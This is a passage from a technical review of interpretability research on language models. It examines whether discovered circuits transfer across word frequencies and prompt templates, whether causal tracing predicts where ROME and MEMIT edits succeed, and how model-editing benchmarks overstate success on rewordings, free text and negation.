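| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.97 |

Most of the disagreement between the circuits found for rare and common words is noise, so their low overlap does not show that the two use mostly different circuits. In the largest model, the overlap is 0.366, but two searches within the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385. This difference is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect the search. Of the edges that appeared in only one condition, about 1% turned up in all three repeated searches.

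In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone had an accuracy of about 0.12. The added edges raised this by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe these edges as unique to one condition, but the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the complete circuits, so the test may have added every edge outside the core. If so, it is good evidence that complete circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

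Circuits transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others.

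They also swapped vectors at the final position between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the swapped vector at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as with swaps within a band. This test doesn't depend on a circuit search, but the swaps worked best in late layers, where the vector may already contain the answer. The result shows that the models represent the answer the same way across bands, which they could do even if they computed it differently.

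### Can the test detect a real difference?

A test that never detected separate mechanisms would also give high transfer scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch to answer in two ways, depending on a cue in the first token of the prompt. With one cue, the model had to find an earlier copy of the last token and output whatever followed it. With the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

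Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that the two rules used separate routes. Removing attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse. The same procedure as before gave very different results here. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Complete circuits still scored 0.577 on the wrong rule, but guessing would score about 0.5 because the scoring compared the two rules' answers with each other.

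This control makes the copying result much more convincing. However, it shows only that the test can detect a large difference in a small model, where one route uses attention and the other uses MLPs. Two routes through the same layers of a large pretrained model would be harder to separate.

The test can also miss differences in token position, which matter for factual recall, because the search keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt. If word order changes where in the prompt a model looks up Angela Merkel's mother tongue, but not which MLPs and heads it uses, the two circuits could be identical and transfer perfectly, even though the steps differ.

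The result also depends on which edges the test keeps. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, not just the edges the search selected. In the Pythia models, this more lenient rule raised the core's accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85. A transfer test that uses this rule could make an incomplete circuit look sufficient, and so make two circuits look interchangeable when they aren't.

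### New templates for the same task

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, varied the templates instead. They first tried to reduce the noise. A popular search method, EAP-IG, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ steps, and scores an edge by its total change in activation $a$ multiplied by the average gradient $g$ of the output. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs in that step:

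$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_k g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_k g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose an edge's activation changes by 0 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 10 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The edge changes only when it has no influence on the output, so its score should be 0. CEAP gives 0, but EAP-IG gives 5. CEAP circuits from repeated samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more.

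Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between singular and plural verbs. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Noise can't easily explain the low overlap between groups, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

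The separation was weaker in two coding tasks, tested on models trained for code. In one ordinary model, the average overlap between templates' circuits was 0.37 and 0.39, compared with about 0.03 for two random circuits of the same size. Those templates therefore seem to share a good deal of their circuits.

The paper's main evidence is overlap, but Wu and colleagues also report one transfer test in detail. They used the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", whose circuits had an overlap of 0.126, and measured the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

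| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the senators prompt made the model favour the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt, but the circuit from the teachers prompt worked fairly well on the senators prompt.

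The two sentences also pose different problems. In the first, the verb has to agree with "senators", several words back, so attention must carry that information to the final position. In the second, the verb has to agree with "parent", which is already at the final position. The model may well follow different steps, but largely because the templates require them. Both tasks are subject-verb agreement, but the same procedure may not suit both.

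### Do the two papers conflict?

The two results are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, but they kept one fixed template and varied the frequency of the nouns. Transfer efficiency stayed between 0.94 and 0.99. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure and found different circuits. New words in the same template therefore seem much less likely to require a different circuit than a new template does.

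In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer between forms of a task on a larger scale. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, such as active and passive versions of the same sentence. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested transfer in both directions for 136 pairs. They counted a transfer as failed if the other variant's circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

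| Outcome | Number of pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap didn't distinguish the pairs that transferred both ways from those that transferred only one way, which is a strong reason not to infer mechanisms from overlap alone. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap.

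The totals mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In this task, a prompt lists objects and boxes and then asks what is in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on questions about that object, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions. That task is close to the copying task in the Pythia experiments, so the two studies agree where they can be compared.

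Rai and colleagues also showed that a successful circuit can combine separate mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 would match the full model and 0 is the baseline with the circuit's components ablated. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. When the researchers searched for a circuit using an equal mix of the two sets of prompts, they found one that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Most of its edges appeared in only one of the two original circuits. A circuit that works on a varied set of factual prompts could likewise be several circuits combined.

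### What exists for factual prompts

None of the tasks so far is factual recall, except perhaps the memorised table in the planted task. The closest evidence about different wordings comes from Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, who looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. Ordinary measures of a circuit's quality can fail badly at this scale. In one example, the full model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The standard ratio is 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the effect. They therefore used

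$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{\text{model} - \text{circuit}}{\text{model} - \text{corrupted model}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

which gives this circuit a score of 0, because it is further from the model's behaviour than the corrupted run is.

They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B on multiple-choice questions about subjects such as medicine and astronomy. For each question, they used GPT-4o to write nine paraphrases, found a circuit for each of the ten versions, and kept the one that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original. With 1.3% of the model's edges, these circuits scored about 0.6 on average. Circuits found using only the original wording needed about 52% of the edges to reach that score.

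The improvement must come from circuits found with paraphrases, so a circuit from one wording often works on another, sometimes better than that wording's own circuit. When two wordings of a question yield different circuits, the search may simply have done badly on one of them. Choosing the best of ten circuits also inflates the score, although the best of ten random circuits did much worse at this size. The corrupted prompts kept the answer options but removed the question, so the circuits include whatever links the question to an option letter, as well as any recall of a fact.

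Wu and Barez also looked for a core that single-prompt circuits share, but in the task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence about John and Mary. For one prompt, they compared seven circuits of about 500 edges each: the prompt's own, five from other prompts in the dataset, and one from an average over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas even two random sets of 500 edges would share only about 8. But the average overlap between circuits was only about 0.3. The prompts differed mainly in their names and objects, so the result doesn't show that circuits share a core across prompt formats, or that they share one when the model recalls facts.

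In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on twelve tasks, including recalling a country's capital, a person's country and a person's profession. Each task had 100 examples, with five paraphrases of each. The researchers averaged the model's gradients over the paraphrases, then looked for directions that many examples shared. For capitals in GPT-2 small, the ten attention heads they ranked highest mattered more to the answer than the ten chosen by standard methods.

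They also found that, in GPT-2 small, one small set of components raised the right answer's score, relative to an alternative, by 0.59 for capitals and 0.82 for people's countries. It changed the scores on the other ten tasks by no more than 0.11. This is causal evidence that the two factual relations share some components that the other tasks hardly use.

Zhang and colleagues average over the paraphrases before ranking any component, so their ranking favours what the wordings have in common and can't reveal a component that only one wording needs. Their result therefore isn't evidence that different wordings share a mechanism. To check whether they do, one could find the heads with three of the paraphrases and test them on the other two.

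### From tested prompts to untested ones

Researchers usually want a mechanism to explain more than the prompts they tested. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of templates for the task. They also argue that changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on new templates.

The second point is sound, and the senators circuit is an example of it. The first doesn't follow, because an unlimited number of templates may use only a few circuits. In their own experiment with GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into just two groups. It is still unknown whether factual prompts also fall into a few groups, but researchers can test this.

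If researchers find a circuit for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and claim that it explains how the model recalls facts, they have to test it on the relations, subjects and formats that the claim covers. The tests should include cases that have caused problems in other experiments, such as facts about parents and CEOs, facts about obscure people, and multiple-choice questions. Researchers also need to find a circuit for each group separately and then compare the circuits, because a search on the pooled prompts could merge several mechanisms into one circuit.

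They would then have to test the circuit on forms that they didn't use to find it. New landmarks in the same sentence are a weak test, since changing the words mattered little in the Pythia experiments. New templates are a better test, but the conclusion is limited by how many are tested. Even if a circuit works on all 20 templates in a random sample, it could still fail on about 14% of all templates, because a circuit with that failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Templates that one researcher writes aren't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

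Successful transfer also doesn't show that the model normally uses circuit A on the prompts in condition B. The circuit may be sufficient for those prompts even if the model relies on a second route. To check this, researchers can remove circuit A and see whether the model still answers them.

| Circuit A alone, on B's prompts | Model without circuit A, on B's prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
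| Succeeds | Fails | B's prompts rely on circuit A |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Circuit A is enough, but there is another route |
| Fails | Fails | B's prompts need parts of circuit A and something more |
| Fails | Succeeds | B's prompts use a different route |

Self-repair complicates the two rows in which the model succeeds without circuit A, since the other route may become important only after the removal.

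Failing to find a second route is weak evidence that none exists unless the test could have detected one. For factual recall, the test would have to distinguish token positions as well as components. A demanding check would be to train a second route into a pretrained model, for example by teaching it some invented facts only as statements and others only as multiple-choice answers. If ablation confirmed that the model used separate components for the two groups, researchers could see whether their transfer test detected the difference amid everything else the model had learned.

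## Does finding where a fact is recalled tell an editor where to change it?

Correcting a fact in a model requires choosing which weights to change. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose them, and in GPT-2 XL it pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. When they rewrote one of those layers, the model gave the new answer, and they concluded that the layer stores facts. This reasoning assumes that tracing identifies a good place to edit and that a successful edit shows where the fact was stored, but later experiments cast doubt on both assumptions.

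### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP, which it treats as a store of keys and values. Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the key $k_*$. The model reads "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, and the editor averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token of the name.
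2. Find the value $v_*$. Gradient descent searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the model answer "Paris". It also tries to preserve the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.
3. Update the matrix. Among all matrices that turn $k_*$ into $v_*$, ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys $K$:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

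Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. For any input $x$, the edit adds the following to the MLP's output:

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 when $x$ is the Space Needle's key, so the output becomes exactly $v_*$. For most other subjects it should be close to 0, which leaves their outputs almost unchanged.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the change needed in the subject's vector after layer 8. It then edits the layers in ascending order, so that layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, but only 21.0% with ROME applied to one fact after another.

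Both methods compute the key from the subject alone, with random text before the name, so the key contains no information about the question, even if the prompt puts the relation first. This design assumes the standard account, in which the model looks facts up at the name. Even if a model normally looked up a fact at the final position, ROME might still change the answer by adding a strong enough signal at the name.

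### Do tracing effects predict successful edits?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to rewordings best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But the tracing and editing results are both averages over many facts, so they could match even if tracing a particular fact gave no information about where to edit it.

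Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they recorded the largest tracing effect at each layer as a share of the probability lost to noise. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

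A score of 1 means the edited model is certain of the new answer. If the best place to edit is where tracing finds the fact, a larger tracing effect at a layer should go with a higher score there. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

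ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing has little variation to explain. Much of that variation must come from the contrast between the last layer and the others. A test in which edits often fail would be more informative. Hase and colleagues partly provide one in further experiments, which vary the editing problem to bring it closer to what tracing measures. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

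| Problem | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | ordinary prompt | make a false answer, "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | ordinary prompt | make the answer the model gives under noise more likely |
| Fact erasure | ordinary prompt | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | ordinary prompt | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | prompt with noise on the subject | make "Spain" more likely |

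They tried each problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Although much of the variation remained, adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The gain was clearest, at about 3 points, when they used fine-tuning for fact forcing, the problem most like tracing. Even then, an editor would have done better by always picking an early-to-middle layer than by following the tracing result.

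The result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other measures of success and another method of localization. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing identifies where the model's vectors carry a fact, which is a different question from where an edit most effectively changes the answer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, which is also the best position for ROME on average.

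### Choosing a layer in newer models

An editor may not need to locate each fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a revised version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the single layer succeeded at least 98.7% of the time in all three models. The gap between the two choices was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. The table shows the WikiBio success rates for two of the models.

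| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

The first column overstates what an editor could achieve, because the researchers picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results. The last column is a fairer criticism of tracing, which missed the best single layer by a wide margin but still did better than choosing layers at random. A gradient-based method usually did better than tracing, but it raised the overall score for GPT-2 XL by only about 2% on average.

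Even when averaged over many facts, tracing effects don't always match the success of edits. Park and Jo moved a window of four edited layers through two diffusion models and compared edit success with tracing effects. In LLaDA, the two had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, but edit success did not follow the same pattern. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly. In both models, though, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and much worse at later tokens.

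Tracing may also be too unstable to guide edits to individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example where the tracing peak for the Eiffel Tower and Paris was at layer 16 with one wording, 12 with another and 20 with a third. A measure that changes this much with wording would correlate poorly with edit success even if where a fact is stored did affect how well an edit works. But the example covers only a handful of prompts, and "remains the most iconic structure in" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "is in the middle of".

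Some editors still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a range of layers in each of six models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 95.22% with layers chosen by tracing and 94.77% with the last three layers, for a version of Gemma3 that handles images. Tracing had a larger advantage on a stricter test of whether edits generalise (75.01 against 70.90), but did slightly worse on a strict test of whether they leave other facts unchanged.

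### Editing from the relation's side

A fact links a subject and a relation, so an editor could attach the new answer to either. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) adapts ROME so that the key represents the relation. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* whether the two kinds of edit are equivalent. They edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J through the subject and through the relation, then tested the new knowledge both ways. The table shows the percentage of ROME edits that succeeded.

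| Model | Side edited | Success on entity test | Success on relation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | entity | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | relation | 27.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | entity | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-J | relation | 31.0 | 100.0 |

Edits from the entity side mostly carried over to the relation test, although success there fell to about 74% with reworded prompts. Edits from the relation side rarely carried over to the entity test. Wei and colleagues also ran causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens, which pointed to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers instead of the usual early site. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately.

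The experiments show that the edits aren't equivalent, but they don't show that the model stores parts of a fact separately. A key taken from the name and a key taken from the relation respond to different inputs, so ROME would treat them differently however the model stored the fact. This can't be the only reason for the gap, because ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL showed the same one (98.8% on the relation test and 23.9% on the entity test). But if a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored, the gap is also poor evidence that its parts are stored in different places. The tracing results, too, could be expected if the model processes the relation later than the name, wherever it stores the fact.

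### Why tracing and editing disagree

The simplest explanation is that an edit overrides the old fact without erasing most of it. Suppose five MLP layers each add 1 to the score of "Seattle". An editor changes one of them so that it adds 6 to "Paris" and nothing to "Seattle". "Paris" then outscores "Seattle" by 6 to 4. If the editor had instead made a sixth layer, which added nothing to "Seattle", add 6 to "Paris", then "Paris" would still have scored higher, by 6 to 5. ROME optimises $v_*$ until the new answer scores highest, so it can succeed at either layer. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

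Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a small intervention can do this. They consider a direction in the MLP's internal vector that combines two parts:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The disconnected part differs between two prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, but it doesn't affect $W$'s output. The dormant part could change the answer but normally has about the same value in both prompts. Patching along $v$ uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part. In their experiments, such patches often changed the model's answer, while replacing the MLP's entire internal vector had almost no effect. If the layer normally supplied the fact, replacing the entire vector should have changed the answer too. They also show that in many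 middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to a closely related intervention along one direction. ROME can therefore work at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B to make its answers more truthful. With a standard editing method, heads chosen by a probe worked far better than random ones. When the researchers optimised the edits instead, random heads often worked as well as the probe's choices. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, five were as effective as fine-tuning across all the heads. Truthfulness isn't a stored fact, but these results also suggest that a powerful enough edit can succeed in many places.

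Alternatively, several layers may each be necessary. If recall passes through layers 4, 8 and 12 in turn, changing any of them could change the answer, even though tracing peaks at only one. This fits the evidence that most facts need a path of several layers. But then edits at other layers should fail, and ROME succeeded at nearly every layer tested in GPT-J. Necessary layers may matter more for erasing a fact, since erasing it means breaking something the model uses.

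Tracing may also show where information passes rather than where the weights hold it, so its peak may come after the lookup. Tests that move weights between models avoid this problem, as the grafting experiments did for newly learned facts. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combines tracing with such a test to choose which layers to change when removing a person's identity from a multimodal model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) looks for the MLPs that perform the lookup by measuring their effect on both the intermediate vectors used in recall and the final answer.

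These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits override the fact | Edits work at layers that never held the fact, and the old answer remains recoverable | Nobody can recover the old answer after such an edit |
| Several layers are each necessary | Disabling any of these layers removes the fact, and edits elsewhere fail | Edits work equally well at other layers |
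| Tracing shows where information passes | Tracing peaks away from the weights that hold the fact, and edits to those weights work better | Tracing finds the right weights but still doesn't predict which edits work |

To test these predictions, researchers need to know where a fact is stored, which they can ensure by controlling which weights learn it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did this with invented people's phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details. They divided the people into groups and trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each group was assigned a random 5% of the weights in a pool that covered most of the model, and training on that group's details could change only those weights. Existing methods for removing information mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method restricted to the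 right weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. They also planted facts in known weights, and a localization score identified those weights almost perfectly (AUROC 0.981). But changing the weights that held a fact was the better choice for only 17 of 36 facts. Changing a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, worked better for 35 of the 36.

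The two studies may disagree because they define success differently. Qian and colleagues scored how much the model forgot, minus the damage to its other abilities. Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover what the model was supposed to have forgotten. Changing the model somewhere other than where a fact is stored could suppress the answer and score well on the first measure, but leave the fact in place and fail the second. This would fit the override explanation. However, both studies tested removing facts, and replacing them may be different.

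A more direct experiment would teach a model some facts through one known layer and others through several. *LACUNA* would have to be redesigned for this, because it scatters each group's weights across the network. Researchers could then trace each fact and compare edits at its true location, at the layer where tracing peaks and at a random layer. After each edit, they would check whether the old answer could still be recovered. Even a clear result might not apply to facts learned in ordinary training, where no one restricts a fact to particular weights.

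## Do edits that pass on narrow fact datasets hold elsewhere?

Many reported success rates for model editing come from two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). An edit passes if the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and to a close rewording, and its answers about some other facts don't change. Users will ask about the edited fact in many other ways. Since recall varies with relation, wording and format, an edit that passes could still fail on those prompts.

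### What the two datasets contain

CounterFact, built by Meng and colleagues, has 21,919 records, each replacing a true answer with a false one. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), Selma Kurz's place of work changes from Vienna to London. A typical record has one statement to edit, two rewordings of it, ten prompts about other subjects and three openings for free text. The model's task is to complete sentences. In most of the CounterFact prompts that Hochman and colleagues sorted, the relation comes before the subject.

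Most of the variety in CounterFact is in its subjects. It has 20,391 subjects but only 749 answers, and *K-Edit* (2025) counts 34 relations. A relation has about 60 possible answers on average, far fewer than the hundreds of names that can answer questions about parents or CEOs.

zsRE consists of questions. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with a fact, a rewording and an unrelated fact. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, give the example "Which fictional universe does Super-man belong to?", with "In which fictional universe does Super-man exist?" as the rewording. As *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) points out, unedited models often already favour the new answers in zsRE. An unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% on the 1,000 facts that Gu and colleagues used.

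### What the scores leave out

Efficacy measures success on the original prompt, generalization measures success on rewordings, and specificity measures whether other facts survive. On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if

$$P(\text{new answer}) > P(\text{old answer})$$

The generalization test makes the same comparison on rewordings of the prompt. The specificity test uses other subjects that share the old answer, such as other people who worked in Vienna, and checks that the old answer is still more likely than the new one.

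An edit therefore passes if "London" has a probability of 0.03 and "Vienna" 0.02, even if the model would output a third word. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of records. ROME's edits passed on nearly all rewordings, but the new answer led by an average of 62.7 percentage points on these, compared with 97.9 on the original prompts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, compared this criterion with an exact match. They tested AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that is designed to avoid weight changes in directions that other facts use. When they required an exact match, its success rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 96.4% to 86.0% on a version of CounterFact and from 86.7% to 42.0% on Wiki-Counterfact.

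The specificity test is also narrow. *SAKE* (2025) notes that CounterFact checks only prompts about other subjects that share the edited fact's relation and original answer. The test doesn't cover other facts about the edited subject, which ROME often failed to preserve in the comparison with RETS.

zsRE's specificity test uses unrelated facts and misses even severe damage. GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, while the same kind of fine-tuning cut CounterFact specificity from 78.1% to 40.4%.

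### One edit, many queries

One CounterFact record specifies an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The table lists queries that a complete edit should handle.

| Test | Query | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Rewording | Danielle Darrieux's first language is | English |
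| Question | What was Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue? | English |
| Reversed query | One actress whose mother tongue is English is | "Danielle Darrieux" becomes more likely |
| Negation | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not | anything but English |
| True or false | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. | True |
| Two steps | Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue originated in the country of | England |
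| Free text | Describe Danielle Darrieux's childhood. | nothing that contradicts the edit |

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME fails on the reversed query. Models often can't reverse facts learned in ordinary training either, so this failure probably comes more from one-way recall than from the editing method.

### Rewordings

*KLOD* (2026) tested reworded prompts by letting the model write its own answer. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of four methods, the model gave the new answer to at least 99.6% of 500 original prompts but only 48.0% to 61.6% of reworded ones.

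Edits may fail on reworded prompts partly because the model represents the subject's name differently in them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the keys that ROME would use for a subject in original and reworded prompts. In GPT-J, the average cosine similarity between these keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Success on reworded questions also fell, from 92.5% for edits at layer 5 to 31.7% for edits at layer 20 in one set of tests.

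ROME's edit has less effect when the key at the subject's name differs from the one the edit stored. Later words can't change the vector at the name, so rewording a prompt can weaken the edit in this way only if it changes the text before the name. This is the clearest case of an edit failing because the wording changes the model's internal representation of the subject.

Edits may also fail because the old answer still competes with the new one. He et al. found that the old answer was still among the model's top ten tokens after 46% of edits. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) put a related sentence before the edited prompt. The success rate was 88.0% when that sentence contained a common term but 72.7% when it contained a rarer one, perhaps because the rarer term is a stronger reminder of the original fact.

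### From a scored answer to free text

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits on QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. They first scored the edits with the standard method, teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens whenever the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "John Russell Hind" and the model begins with "James", it is still given "John" before it predicts the second token. Teacher forcing also stops the model's output at the length of the correct answer.

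They then made the test more realistic in steps, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The table shows the scores in percent, with each row adding one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
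| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

A little over half of ROME's total loss comes from the last step. Models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In these cases the model retrieves the new answer but doesn't stop after it, probably because the edit optimised only a short target. This looks more like overfitting than a different way of recalling the fact.

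The scoring method also affected success rates more than the dataset did. Averaged over several editing methods and three models, success fell under realistic scoring from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. These averages include GRACE, a method that almost always failed under realistic scoring. ROME in Llama-3-8B still scored 87.7% on CounterFact and 69.1% on QAEdit under the same scoring.

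### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits per dataset with each of nine methods, then added "not" to the test prompts. They also edited models with negated statements and tested them on positive ones. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target answer after MEMIT edits.

| Dataset | Positive edit, positive test | Positive edit, negated test | Negated edit, positive test |
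|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact version | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The paper concludes that the edits exploit a shortcut from the name to the answer, much as adversarial attacks change a model's output without changing the meaning of its input. It describes a collapse on all four datasets, but on Wiki-Counterfact none of the nine methods gave the target answer to more than 8.2% of negated prompts in this model.

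Some of this is unsurprising given the word order. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not", the negation comes after the name, so the edit adds the same signal whether or not the sentence is negated, and later processing has to account for "not". The same is true of facts learned in ordinary training. An edit may produce an unusually strong signal, which would make the negation harder to apply.

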